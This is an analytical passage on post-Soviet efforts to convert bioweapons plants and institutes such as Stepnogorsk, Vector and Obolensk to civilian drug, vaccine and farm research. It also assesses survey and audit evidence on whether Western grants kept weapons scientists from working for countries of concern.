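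When visitors saw the main production building in June 1998, its tanks, pipes and power lines were in good condition, but the building needed massive repairs. It also lacked the quality-control systems required by Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), and Western drug companies would not invest without them. Weapons work had required strict containment to protect the staff and surroundings from the product. A drug maker must also show that every batch is pure and consistent, which takes different procedures and a lot of paperwork.

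The plants' managers had no experience of markets. Under the Soviet system they had one customer, which paid for the plant whether or not it produced anything. While the plants were reorganising, foreign drug companies moved into Kazakhstan. Russian factories that had been partners in the Soviet network became competitors. Kazakh plants that had served the whole Soviet Union were losing sales even at home, where a poor economy kept demand low.

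More money would have helped, but Stepnogorsk probably needed far more than anyone offered. The Kazakh government's $1 million and the joint venture's $5.8 million came to $6.8 million for a whole range of products. Planners had wanted the plant to make insulin since 1989. According to the National Research Council's *Biological Science and Biotechnology in Russia* (2006), a Russian firm called Natsionalnie Biotekhnologii spent $9.3 million between 1996 and 2002 to bring insulin alone to market. The firm had to patent its technology, complete clinical trials, register the drug and build a trial production line before it planned a full-size factory with a foreign partner. Its main investor was Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, which could wait years for a return.

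One successful drug cost more than all the civilian investment planned for Stepnogorsk, even though it used a pilot line rather than 25 buildings.

Other former weapons sites in Kazakhstan converted more easily. The farm-disease institute at Gvardeyskiy had fewer and much smaller pieces of military equipment to convert, and it did so without a foreign partner. The anti-plague institute in Almaty had always used equipment mostly suited to civilian work. Both kept at least half their staff. Unlike Stepnogorsk, they had products that local buyers or the health service already needed, and they had much less space to heat, though their staff were not obviously more skilled.

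### Biopreparat as a drug company

Biopreparat became a joint-stock company. It stopped funding Russia's weapons institutes but kept ties with them. Rival interests fought over its most valuable assets, and the network was eventually split among state agencies and private owners.

According to a 2003 company booklet, which the National Research Council reproduces in part, Biopreparat "integrates" 20 industrial enterprises that make a thousand products. The booklet claims that more than 36,000 people work in production and that the group accounts for nearly 35 per cent of Russia's output of medical products. It also claims that the group leads the country in blood substitutes and in certain drugs, including antibiotics. The booklet names factories in Kurgan, Penza, Saransk, Krasnoyarsk and Moscow.

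These are Biopreparat's own figures, and "integrates" is vague. The Moscow factory, Moskhimfarmpreparaty, was legally a state enterprise, so Biopreparat cannot have owned it outright. The group's share of sales was also much smaller than its share of output, because about 70 per cent of the $3.7 billion Russians spent on medicines in 2002 went on imports. Biopreparat made about 8 billion roubles ($260 million) of drugs a year, which was roughly 7 per cent of the market, or a little more after allowing for the difference between factory and pharmacy prices.

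Even so, some plants stayed in business, in sharp contrast to Stepnogorsk, and the Kurgan factory seems to have lasted longest. Binnopharm Group's *Production Facilities* lists a drug plant in the city, almost certainly the same one, that dates from 1958, now has more than 30 production lines and is among Kurgan's main employers. Moskhimfarmpreparaty was also still selling drugs in the early 2000s, and the National Research Council names it among Russia's notable producers.

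Factories like these already had products, customers and workers who made drugs every day, an advantage that no conversion programme could have given Stepnogorsk. Their medicines had sold throughout the Soviet Union, and Biopreparat had also exported to many developing countries. If one of its drug factories also kept some wartime weapons capacity, it could lose the weapons work and still have its main business. The survival of such factories is therefore weak evidence that a weapons plant can be converted.

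The plants that survived did not necessarily prosper. Russian makers of health products were using less than 25 per cent of their capacity in the early 2000s, and many of their lines were out of date. Quality standards were a problem throughout the industry. Of ten Russian factories and institutes making vaccines in 2003, only one met GMP, although a new law required all of them to comply by 2005. This suggests that the lack of GMP was not enough by itself to make Stepnogorsk fail. A Russian factory without it could still sell cheap generic drugs at home, but Stepnogorsk needed foreign investors and had no large home market.

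ICN, the American company that had once shown an interest in Stepnogorsk, eventually did well in the region. Its plants in Russia made it the country's sixth-largest drug supplier in 2002.

### From research project to product

The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention tried to create civilian work by developing products instead of rescuing plants. GAO found that none of its biotechnology projects had reached the market by 1999. This was damaging for a programme with a commercial purpose, but the programme was only five years old and its projects were small. They averaged about $220,000 each, and some of that money stayed in the United States. The Russian insulin project took six years and cost about 40 times as much.

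The antibiotic roseofungin shows how slowly a product could move toward production. In 1993, Biomedpreparat was planning to manufacture it. In autumn 1998, scientists were still working out the basis for producing it, and it was the subject of one of four new Energy Department projects with Kazakhstan's National Center for Biotechnology, worth $771,000 in total.

From fiscal 2000 the department moved away from basic research and favoured larger projects in which a company paid part of the development costs. A company that risks its own money has a reason to ask early who will buy the product. The change may have contributed to the roughly 700 lasting jobs that the companies' association later reported, but that count does not separate projects begun under the new rules from older ones.

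Few Russian institutes considered marketing early in a project. The National Research Council found that researchers often turned to commercialisation only when they realised that a project without customers would have to stop. Institutes rarely dropped a project because it looked unlikely to sell.

They also concentrated on vaccines, a much smaller market than drugs. Russia's medical research academy told the council that far more research went into vaccines than into drugs. Yet the vaccines Russia made and imported in 2002 were worth about $81 million, compared with $3.7 billion for drugs. Former weapons biologists were well suited to vaccine research, but the country's total vaccine sales could have supported only a small industry.

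Anyone who had a marketable product still faced the usual difficulties of doing business in Russia. Banks expected borrowers to repay within six months, but a drug needs years of trials before it can be sold. Inspectors came repeatedly, licensing was complicated, courts rarely enforced patents, and companies suspected that officials awarded health contracts unfairly.

Some institutes did well on grants, which can look like commercial success. Bozheyeva and colleagues presented the immunology institute at Lyubuchany as a model for Kazakhstan, relying on a 1996 article by Anthony Rimmington, a British specialist on the Soviet biological industry. The institute had won $1 million from the ISTC, as well as money from NASA, the European Union and others, but nothing in the account suggests that it had found customers. It was paying staff $400 to $600 a month when a typical Russian scientist earned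 no more than $50, and people who had left were coming back. But its staff fell by three quarters between 1990 and 1999, so the revival was either brief or too small to make up for the earlier losses.

Biokhimmash, an institute in Moscow, did find commercial work for its engineers. In Soviet times it designed specialised production equipment for what the National Research Council calls biodefence facilities, and Stepnogorsk had officially been the Kazakh branch of what appears to be the same institute. By 2003 its 200 specialists were part of Elevar, a construction company that made good profits from building breweries and food-processing plants. Elevar was willing to spend some of those profits on the institute's research into new drugs and veterinary medicines. Brewers had more use for the engineers' knowledge of plant construction than drug companies had for the Stepnogorsk plant.

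Private firms that grew out of research institutes had the most success with diagnostic test kits. The council lists Vector-Best, an offshoot of the virology institute Vector, among some 20 Russian companies making good-quality kits. Medical Technology Holding, which drew on the expertise of a Moscow epidemiology institute and was backed by the large Russian conglomerate Sistema, started with kits for hepatitis B and HIV and later moved into other products. The council does not link Medical Technology Holding to former weapons scientists, so the company is stronger evidence that institute research could be sold commercially than that weapons scientists were successfully redirected.

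Test kits suited small firms because making them did not require a large factory, and state health departments bought most of them. Russian companies also competed well with imports. They sold about $16 million of kits in 2002, up 31 per cent from the year before, while imports stayed at about $5 million. But the whole market was worth only about $21 million, which could support a number of small firms but would not have kept a plant the size of Stepnogorsk fully used.

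## What vaccine, drug and farm research did the institutes do?

The redirected scientists mostly studied ordinary infectious diseases, including hepatitis, measles, tuberculosis and infections of poultry and cattle. Two former Biopreparat institutes did a large share of the medical work. The National Academies' *Department of Health and Human Services (Biotechnology Engagement Program)* lists about 60 projects that the US health department funded through the ISTC. Vector, the virology institute in Siberia, took part in 23 of them, and the microbiology institute at Obolensk in 15.

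### Vaccines and tests from Vector

Vector's first ISTC projects grew out of a seminar at the institute in December 1994. They were for vaccines against hepatitis A and measles, and within two years Russia was producing both, according to the National Academies' *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology Vector*. Vaccines usually take much longer than two years to develop, so Vector had probably done much of the work before the grants began. The account draws partly on information from Vector and does not give the number of doses made or sold.

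This success did not immediately bring more ISTC money. Foreign funding grew after the Defense Department's pilot projects of 1997 and the start of the health department's programme in 1999. By 2002, foreign funding made up more than 25 per cent of Vector's budget.

Much of that money paid for research on which disease strains were circulating in Russia. The largest project of this kind covered measles and mumps and had a budget of $1.3 million for 2002–2008. Others covered hepatitis C, rubella and drug-resistant tuberculosis. This research helps a health service trace outbreaks and choose tests, but it gives an institute nothing to sell. The reference blood samples that Vector developed for hepatitis B tests had a more direct use, and in 2007 the health department paid for a similar set for hepatitis C.

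One project that Vector worked on led to a test that doctors use. From 2001 to 2005, Vector worked with the Engelhardt Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow on a tuberculosis biochip, a small plate that carries many genetic tests at once, with a budget of $678,000. The National Research Council's *Applications of Science in the Public and Private Sectors* (2013) reports that the Engelhardt Institute's test takes 18 hours instead of the usual six to ten weeks, and that Russian hospitals now use its biochips. Most of the credit belongs to the Engelhardt Institute, which had funding for the technology from four American and three Russian organisations.

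HIV vaccines were a less successful investment. Vector and the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in St Petersburg, another leading Biopreparat institute, had five HIV vaccine projects between 2001 and 2008, with a combined budget of $2.1 million. The largest gave the St Petersburg institute $710,000 over four years for laboratory and clinical development. The Russian online newspaper Век (2026) reported that Vector was testing a new HIV vaccine on laboratory animals in July 2026. Much richer laboratories have also failed to produce an HIV vaccine, so this outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the Russian scientists.

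### Smallpox research under international supervision

Vector had the fewest rivals in smallpox research, because only Vector and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may keep the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) decided in 1996 to destroy both stocks, but postponed this partly out of fear that hostile states or terrorists had obtained the virus. In 1999 it convened a committee to oversee all research on the live virus and safety inspections at both sites, as described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Vector's smallpox projects therefore had WHO oversight as well as the ISTC's usual checks.

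The WHO wanted faster diagnosis, a better understanding of the disease and a drug to treat it. GAO reported that in March 2000 officials were reviewing at least four proposals from Vector, costing about $5 million in total. The health department's list includes four projects on smallpox and related viruses, budgeted at $3.8 million in total. Most of that was for two projects, one to preserve and sequence smallpox genomes ($1.34 million) and one to search for drugs ($1.37 million). The Defense Department shared the cost of both.

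Vector and the CDC sequenced the genomes of several smallpox strains, including the first from the milder form of the disease, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Frontiers of Biological Research* (2013). The partnership was often difficult. The Council's *Ensuring Appropriate Use of Biological Assets* (2013) describes slow approvals in both countries, trouble getting money to the researchers and exchanging reagents, and breaks in communication between the partners. The report's committee still judged the work generally successful, based on its members' own observations. Joint research ended in 2007, although the ISTC listed the two largest projects until July 2011.

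Vector's finished smallpox products came much later. Russia registered Vector's vaccine, OrthopoxVac, in 2022. Vector designed it to be gentler than the older live vaccine, which causes side effects, most of them mild, in 20 to 30 per cent of people. In *The Humoral and Cellular Immune Response to the Administration of OrthopoxVac Vaccine*, Shchelkunov, Prudnikova and colleagues (2025) studied 76 volunteers, including unvaccinated people and people who had received the older vaccine, and concluded that one dose gives an immune response that lasts at least three years.

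Their figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. Three years after a single dose, only 53 per cent of the volunteers had virus-blocking antibodies above the study's threshold, compared with everyone who had received the older vaccine. But the groups had only 15 and seven people respectively, and antibodies are only one part of immunity. All the authors work at Vector. The institute plans to follow another 40 volunteers until December 2028, according to *Вакцину против оспы проверят на 40 добровольцах в центре «Вектор»* (2026), from the local news site Новосибирские новости.

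Russia has also registered a smallpox drug, NIOCH-14, which Vector developed with a chemistry institute in Novosibirsk. The head of the country's public-health service announced the registration in September 2026, according to *В России зарегистрировали препарат против оспы* (2026), a report by the television channel Первый канал. The chemistry institute was not a partner in the American-funded search for smallpox drugs, so there is no direct evidence that the grant led to NIOCH-14. The grant may have helped indirectly by keeping Vector's specialists at work when funding was short.

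Since nobody has smallpox, the everyday use of both products is against related infections such as mpox, for which Russia has also approved the vaccine. Governments also want smallpox vaccines and drugs in reserve, and in 2024 the WHO's member states agreed to keep the virus for further research. Their next review is due by 2029.

### Tuberculosis and chicken farms at Obolensk

Nine of Obolensk's 15 health department projects were on tuberculosis, with combined budgets of about $4.4 million. Drug-resistant strains were a serious problem in Russia, and doctors needed to know quickly which drugs would still work. Obolensk received $242,000 to develop materials for growing and testing the bacteria, and later $474,600 for a rapid test kit. The largest project, at $1.37 million, was to set up a clinical trials centre with a Moscow medical university. There is no public account of how many hospitals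 adopted the kit.

Obolensk also did farm research. From 2004, its scientists and American colleagues developed bacteriocins, proteins that some bacteria make to kill their competitors. The team used these proteins against Campylobacter, which lives in the intestines of chickens and is a common cause of food poisoning. In laboratory tests, treated birds had millions of times less Campylobacter than untreated ones. The team applied for patents and hoped the proteins could replace some antibiotics, but by 2012 the proteins had not become a commercial product.

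A scientist who had spent a career on secret work also needed a public reputation, so that other funders would know whom they were paying. The National Research Council considered this essential to permanent redirection. Building a reputation also took basic skills such as scientific English, which Tobi Nagel taught at a free two-week workshop in Moscow funded by an American foundation. More than half of the students came from Obolensk. Nagel's *Retraining in Moscow* describes one of them as a kindly older man whose business card read "Head of Anthrax Laboratory."

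### From crop disease to resistant wheat

The institute at Gvardeyskiy in Kazakhstan had an easier start because its Soviet research was already about farming. It opened in 1958 under the Ministry of Agriculture, inside a military settlement. It studied viruses of livestock and poultry as well as rust, a fungal disease of cereals, and had a vaccine plant. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that the military ordered it to study how well crops resisted various diseases, possibly from the 1970s. Plant breeders need that knowledge, which could also help someone attack a harvest.

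Moscow stopped the military work in 1991. The director and some specialists left for institutes in Russia, and Kazakhstan's agriculture ministry could not find a good use for those who stayed. A new director, Seydigappar Mamadaliyev, began moving the institute to civilian research, and in 1993 it joined the National Center for Biotechnology.

By 1998 the institute had 230 employees, compared with more than 400 in Soviet times. It worked mainly on vaccines and diagnostic tests for animal viruses, and on breeding wheat that could resist yellow and brown rust. It had two ISTC grants and some money from the US Energy Department. It also supplied vaccines and serums to Kazakh farms. Mamadaliyev said that its plant could meet the whole country's demand for veterinary vaccines, though this describes its capacity rather than its sales.

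The institute, now called the Research Institute for Biological Safety Problems, has kept both specialities. Its website, biosafety.kz, lists laboratories for animal and human infections and one for plant health.

### Following bird viruses across continents

The US Department of Agriculture's poultry laboratory in Athens, Georgia, began working with Russian scientists in 2000 and with Kazakh scientists in 2002. They studied avian influenza and Newcastle disease, a viral infection that kills poultry and can stop a country's exports. One partner, Gvardeyskiy, had studied Newcastle disease in Soviet times. Others included Vector and the animal health institute at Vladimir, which had belonged to the Soviet programme to develop weapons against livestock.

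*International Biological Engagement Programs Facilitate Newcastle Disease Epidemiological Studies* (Miller, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2015) describes how the partners and an American laboratory divided the work. The partners collected samples from poultry and wild birds. The American laboratory supplied standard procedures, so that results from different countries could be compared, and helped analyse the viruses. The State Department paid for most of the work.

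In one study, Vector and laboratories in the United States and Japan compared 73 Newcastle disease viruses from wild birds. Some of the Russian viruses were closely related to North American ones, which suggests that migrating birds carry them between continents. None of the 73 was the dangerous type, so the study did not show that wild birds spread deadly outbreaks. Data from Russia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also suggested routes by which birds might carry the disease into Europe.

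By 2015 the laboratory had run 14 projects with its partners, not all of them in former Soviet states. Its scientists had made 32 visits to Russia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and it had hosted 30 visitors and trained 57 scientists from 21 countries. The programme had become a worldwide disease-monitoring network, and many of the people in it had never worked on weapons. Miller and colleagues work for the laboratory and are reviewing their own programme, but the virus comparisons are published and others can check them.

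Other farm research was closer to a finished product. American agencies paid for Russian work on vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of cattle that also infects American bison. The researchers compared Russian and American vaccines to find the best ones, and Russia improved its vaccination methods.

### A research grant is different from a sale

Foreign grants, including the $1 million from the ISTC, let the immunology institute at Lyubuchany raise pay to $400–600 a month and draw staff back.

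But even if all $1 million had gone on pay, at an average of $500 a month, it would have supported the 480 people who worked there in 1990 for about four months, or the 120 who were left in 1999 for less than a year and a half. When the money ran out, the institute had to find another grant. Between 2004 and 2012 it shared a health department project on immune cells with a Moscow institute. The budget was $584,028, or less than $70,000 a year for the two institutes together.

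The Central Research Institute of Epidemiology in Moscow, which was not a Biopreparat institute, set up a small company called InterLabService with American help. By 2011 the company had a growing and profitable business in diagnostic kits. Its customers wanted the kits for their own patients, so it could expect repeat orders. Lyubuchany's funders, by contrast, were paying partly to keep weapons scientists busy, and their interest would fade as the danger seemed to recede.

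Few projects succeeded commercially, however. The United States Industry Coalition, which reported the 700 lasting jobs, counted about 20 per cent of the Energy Department's projects as commercial successes by 2012. About 150 projects were in Russia, and roughly 30 per cent of those were biomedical. At the same success rate, about nine biomedical projects would have succeeded. The National Research Council also found that Russian research institutes had produced few lasting, profitable businesses.

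### Counting papers in Kazakhstan

In two studies, researchers have tried to measure what cooperative research achieved in Kazakhstan. For *A Case History in Cooperative Biological Research* (2019), Yeh, Parekh and colleagues used public records and interviews to reconstruct the history of the US Defense Department's projects there. The department had spent more than $20 million on over 25 studies since 2005. Work from 2009 to 2014 produced at least 12 peer-reviewed papers and 60 conference presentations.

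Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues (2021), in *Building Scientific Capability and Reducing Biological Threats*, also covered German and British programmes and sent a questionnaire to 37 colleagues who had taken part. The eleven who replied reported between 2 and 18 publications each, and most went to one to three international conferences a year. Yeh and colleagues also observe that American and British partners used to write the joint papers, but Kazakh scientists now lead more of them.

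That change in authorship is better evidence of scientific capability than the number of papers, because a local scientist can be listed far down on a paper that foreigners planned and wrote. But 11 replies from people who had received the money are weak evidence about a whole country. Many of the authors also came from institutions that had taken part. The 2021 study acknowledges that nobody had examined the programmes' long-term effect on everyday research.

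Low publication counts can also understate the value of research. A large project on diseases carried by ticks and rodents found infections in parts of Kazakhstan where nobody had recorded them before. But its laboratories could not sequence the microbes' genes, and rules barred the team from sending genetic material abroad. The project produced 21 conference presentations but only two papers. American scientists who had visited the laboratories in Russia thought the work there was better than its publication record suggested.

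Publication counts are much weaker evidence about security. They show that a scientist can do research that other scientists accept, but someone who publishes research on ticks could still advise a foreign weapons programme. They also don't separate former weapons scientists from younger colleagues. The Kazakh research programme began in 2005, 14 years after the Soviet collapse, so some of its researchers were probably too young to have worked on weapons. A better measure of security would track the people who had the dangerous knowledge, including those who never joined a project, and account for whether research on dangerous microbes maintained weapons skills.

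### Who needed the institutes?

Institutes that worked on public health or animal disease generally found a civilian role more easily than the drug factories, mainly because governments needed that work every year. In 2005 Vector and Obolensk came under Russia's public-health service, which gave them steady funding and could use their laboratories to identify outbreaks. The institute at Vladimir built a substantial business in animal vaccines.

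Laboratory support services could be useful too. At Pushchino, near Moscow, the Soviet Defence Ministry had built an $18 million centre for breeding and testing animals. In 1999 the United States spent about $500,000 improving the centre's rodent facility, which won international accreditation in 2004 and could supply animals to researchers across Russia.

But useful work also needed someone willing to pay for it. One of Vector's pilot projects in 1997 was a test kit for opisthorchiasis, a liver-fluke infection that people catch from raw fish and that is common in western Siberia. Neither government considered it a priority, and the work stopped. Lyubuchany was also a research institute with capable staff, but it had no regular service to provide to a ministry and shrank. Gvardeyskiy had obvious products but lacked direction for about two years, until a new director found a use for them.

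A factory could also succeed if it had the right customers. The only significant plant conversion the United States supported in Russia was at Sibbiopharm, in the Siberian town of Berdsk. Between 2006 and 2010 the State Department helped remove several large fermentation tanks and modernise the rest of the plant. The company went on to make enzyme products for animal feed, crop protection and food companies, which did not require it to make sterile medicines.

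## Did civilian work stop scientists from selling weapons expertise?

Civilian grants probably made some scientists less willing to take their skills to a hostile state, but nobody has shown how many transfers the grants prevented. Western governments had paid former weapons scientists for about ten years before anyone systematically compared those who had received grants with those who had not. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber made the first such comparison by surveying Russian scientists. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, they wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective.

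### The Ball–Gerber survey

Ball and a co-author surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia. The nuclear ministry would not let them into its institutes, so they chose others whose research could be relevant to weapons. The State Department paid for the survey through the ISTC programme to find out whether its grants were working. Ball presented the results in a December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, and the two published them in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

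The main question was whether a scientist would consider moving to a "rogue" state, such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, to work in the same field. Overall, 21 per cent would. Grant recipients were about half as likely to consider it as everyone else:

| Group | Share of the sample | Would consider a "rogue" state |
|---|---|---|
| Received a Western grant | 50% | 12% |
| Applied without success | 12% | 25% (with the group below) |
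| Never applied | 38% | 25% (with the group above) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points. In a random sample of 600, the margin of error would be about six points either way. The true margin is wider because scientists at one institute share a director, a town and a payroll, so 600 people from 20 institutes provide less information than 600 chosen at random from all over Russia.

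The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. Half the sample had grants, so the overall figure should be 18.5 per cent, the average of 12 and 25, rather than 21. Ball and Gerber may have adjusted the two figures for other differences between the groups. The real gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than reported, but it probably exists.

### Did the grants cause the difference?

Ball concluded that "the programs work". That follows only if the grants changed people's minds, but recipients may already have differed from other scientists before they received any money. A scientist who applied for a Western grant presumably wanted to work with Westerners, and may never have had much interest in working for Iran. American reviewers also favoured good science, so recipients probably had better prospects elsewhere.

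Selection could also have worked the other way, because the State Department gave priority to senior weapons scientists and to the institutes that worried it most. If it managed to pick the people most at risk, the grants did more good than the 13-point gap suggests. But the survey appears to have counted all Western grants, including those with no security purpose. On balance, the simple comparison more likely overstates the grants' effect.

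Ball and Gerber also found that older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing as the rest. Ball named these factors in the lecture but did not say which of them the 12 and 25 per cent figures adjust for. Even adjusting for all of them would not account for ambition, foreign contacts or what a scientist thought of the West before the first grant.

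Ball and Gerber found that recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, which strengthens the case for the Western grants. Scientists in both groups had persuaded someone to fund their research, so the gap probably doesn't just reflect differences in ability. It could still reflect whether they already liked the West.

The fairest comparison would be with the scientists who had applied for Western money and failed to get it, but Ball grouped them with those who had never applied. Even if Ball had separated them, there were only about 70, so the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points, nearly as large as the gap itself.

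### From considering a move to making one

The survey asked about working in one's own field, so a biologist who wanted to teach at a university in Tehran could honestly have said yes to a job in Iran without agreeing to build a weapon there. Others may have hidden their real views, since grant recipients had an obvious reason to reassure the funder paying for the survey.

The survey also reached only scientists who were still at their institutes a decade or so after the Soviet collapse. It missed anyone who had already gone to Iran or had left science to run a shop. Those who had left science might have been either less of a proliferation risk than their former colleagues or more desperate.

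It is also unclear how far the results apply to Biopreparat. The published abstract describes the respondents as Russian scientists with expertise in weapons of mass destruction, but the sample included people who had never worked on weapons, since Ball and Gerber compared them with those who had. Ball's lecture gave no separate results for biologists or former bioweapons specialists. The survey found that weapons experience made no difference, so bioweapons scientists may have answered much like everyone else, but a survey of this size could easily miss a difference in so small a group.

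A rough calculation suggests that far fewer scientists may have gone to countries of concern than were willing to consider it. If 21 per cent of the 5,000 senior bioweapons scientists in the ISTC official's estimate had been willing to consider working in a "rogue" state, that would have been 1,050 people. According to press reports in the 1990s, at least five Russian bioweapons scientists were working in Iran. Even if ten times as many, 50, went to countries of concern, they would have been only about one in 20 of those willing to consider it.

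The ISTC funded about 745 senior bioweapons scientists in the 1990s. If the grants reduced the share who were willing to go by 13 points, 97 fewer people would have been willing, and about five fewer would have gone. The figure of 50 is a guess, and the estimate of five rises or falls in proportion to it. But the calculation shows that a programme could halve the number of willing people and still prevent only a handful of moves. Preventing even a handful might have been worth the $8.5 million the United States spent on those grants, if one of those scientists knew how to run a weapons programme.

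### Refused approaches and secret evidence

More direct evidence comes from officials at three of GAO's six institutes, who said they had refused foreign offers because of their pledge to the United States. The programmes could plausibly have worked this way because institutes that depended on American grants risked losing them, and directors knew from the pledge what conduct would put the grants at risk.

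But these officials were speaking to auditors who worked for Congress, which funded the grants, so directors had good reason to mention offers they had refused and conceal any they had accepted. US officials had identified the six institutes as representative of the former Soviet programme, but all six received American assistance. The officials' answers therefore don't show how institutes without grants responded to similar visitors.

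At least one refusal may have had little to do with American money. In 1997 an Iranian delegation invited Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of the Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow, and some colleagues to work in Tehran for a while. Lipkin told the story to the press, and Issues in Science and Technology reports that the institute turned the Iranians down. The United States did not pay for the improvements to the animal centre at the institute's Pushchino branch until 1999. The institute may have had other Western grants by 1997, but it may also have refused because its leaders did not want to help Iran.

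State and Defense Department officials told GAO that Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts at 15 or more former bioweapons institutes since 1997. They also said they had evidence from at least 15 institutes that the American programmes had discouraged cooperation with such countries. They showed GAO classified material to support this, but GAO could not publish it.

That material might be very good, since an intelligence report could record who made an offer, who refused it and why. Publishing such a report would have put the source in danger. But people outside government can't tell whether the officials had such reports or had only counted institutes that took American money and made no known deal with Iran. They also can't tell whether the 15 institutes that foreigners approached were the same 15 where the programmes reportedly succeeded. If they were, the officials were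 reporting success at every institute they knew had been approached, which would be a surprisingly good record.

The officials were also asking for more money at the time. GAO saw the classified evidence and did not object to it, which is some reason to trust it. But GAO did not evaluate whether the programmes' safeguards were sufficient or effective.

Even a director who kept the pledge could not guarantee that all staff would. None of the officials GAO met knew of a scientist who had moved to a country of concern, but Alibek and various press reports described such moves.

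### Where the emigrants went

Institute officials said that most of the scientists who emigrated from the six institutes went to the United States or Europe. Smithson's figure of about 300 emigrants from Biopreparat as a whole probably comes from Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser on threat reduction. The emigrants in Weber's figure had gone to "the United States, Europe, and elsewhere", and Issues in Science and Technology adds that nobody knew how many were in countries of concern.

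In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Shalkovskyi (2002) attributes to Weber a figure of 3,000 emigrants, which is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that a third of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had emigrated by 1995, while Shalkovskyi himself estimates that at least a few hundred chemical and biological weapons scientists left Russia.

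Other figures also point to the lower number. Shalkovskyi reports an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated from Russia, another ten left science for other work inside the country. Obolensk had lost 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates by 1996. If one in 11 of those who left had emigrated, that would be about 2.5 per cent of the original number. The same share of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers would be roughly 230 people. The ratio describes Russian science in general, so this is only a check on the size of the number, but the result is much closer to 300 than to 3,000.

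Emigration to the West was mostly good for security, since a biologist in a Maryland laboratory was unlikely to be working for Iran. But to a government worried about the spread of weapons expertise, one emigrant in Tehran might matter more than 299 in Boston. The National Academies also noted in a 1996 assessment of the ISTC that overall departure figures did not show whether the best scientists were leaving. They quoted a study by an international research institute suggesting that leading researchers and experienced specialists left first.

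### Why nobody could count the harmful moves

Counting the weapons scientists who went to countries of concern would have required a list of weapons scientists. Russia was reluctant to provide one, mainly for national security reasons. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, explains in *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) that American officials could have insisted on a list, but that this might have delayed cooperation indefinitely. Some programmes avoided the question, and others found ways to guess.

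The most direct method was to ask scientists to fill in a short checklist of their weapons-related knowledge, but the programmes made little effort to check the answers. Institute managers had an incentive to exaggerate because they knew that a project with more weapons experts was more likely to be approved, and approval brought equipment and money for overheads. One programme treated anyone old enough to have worked at a weapons institute in Soviet times as a weapons scientist. Another counted anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential bioweapons scientist.

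Weiner estimates that at least half of the programmes' resources, and probably more, went to people with no skills relevant to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This roughly matches the early biology projects, where senior weapons scientists made up 45 per cent of the teams, though some of the other members also had relevant skills.

In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, Weiner notes that, within the American programmes, only some staff who worked with former bioweapons specialists drew up a joint list of experts or institutes. Such a list could help officials decide whom to fund, but they could not use it to find out what had become of people who had already left.

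The programmes covered only scientists who still worked at their institutes. In 2011, for example, press reports named a former Soviet nuclear specialist as the outside expert who had supposedly helped Iran, but he denied it. He had left his institute in 1989, before any of the programmes existed, and would not have been eligible for them. The 500 biotechnologists who left Stepnogorsk were in much the same position.

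Tucker warned in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists who never left Russia might still work for foreign customers, sell copies of documents, or send advice by email or fax, which he called "moonlighting by modem". According to The Diplomat, the American programmes tended to assume that a scientist who sold expertise would emigrate, and paid too little attention to the internet and to what scientists presented at conferences in places like Iran. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) add in *Diversion of Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Expertise* that skilled technicians, retired staff and administrators could supply sensitive information.

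The known cases are therefore a minimum. The true number could be only slightly higher, because a foreign weapons programme that employed dozens of Russians would have been hard to hide for long. But a few people giving occasional advice from home could easily have gone unnoticed.

### People engaged and people redirected

The programmes could not count transfers that had not happened, so they counted the people they paid. Weiner thinks this changed their goal. They originally aimed to move weapons experts into permanent civilian jobs. In practice, the ISTC, its sister centre in Kyiv and the Energy Department's programme kept returning to "engagement", which meant giving scientists short-term income through joint research.

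By Weiner's account, the American programmes could report engaging tens of thousands of experts from all weapons fields, but they created a few thousand jobs at most. The science centres and the Energy Department's programme did not keep accurate records of the jobs they created or check whether those jobs still existed a few years later. The gap in biology looks similar. About 10,000 specialists worked on ISTC projects, and the Energy Department's projects created about 700 lasting jobs.

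Engaging scientists was easier than creating jobs for them in a country with little experience of markets, and it produced large numbers to show a sceptical Congress. The agencies that paid for research through the ISTC also often had no interest in job creation. Partner projects were supposed to help scientists find lasting work, but US government agencies provided more than 90 per cent of the projects' funding at the Moscow centre, and most of those agencies wanted short-term research.

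Weiner's most serious charge is that engagement shifted money from the people of greatest concern to younger scientists. The people of greatest concern were older experts who had lost their Soviet salaries and had few skills that a Russian company wanted. Joint research suited younger scientists better, and many of them expected to stay in the weapons complex anyway. Weiner's evidence is mainly about nuclear scientists. In biology, the early grants did reach many senior weapons scientists, if the institutes described their staff honestly.

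Supporters could reply that the grants were meant to provide temporary income. Tucker and Vogel (2000), in *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How*, argue that the programmes let scientists stay at home, support their families and "live in dignity" without selling what they knew. In their view, outside money helped to prevent a major exodus during the economic crisis. By that standard, a grant succeeded if it kept a scientist from selling weapons expertise during the worst years, even if it never led to a job.

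Weiner accepts part of this. Business connections and training took time, and the scientists were already in desperate need, so short-term income made sense as a first step. The disagreement is about how long that step should have lasted. The case for short-term income was a good reason to pay for research in 1995 or 1999, but it is much less convincing for the later 2000s, when the Russian economy had recovered and the programmes were still counting participants.

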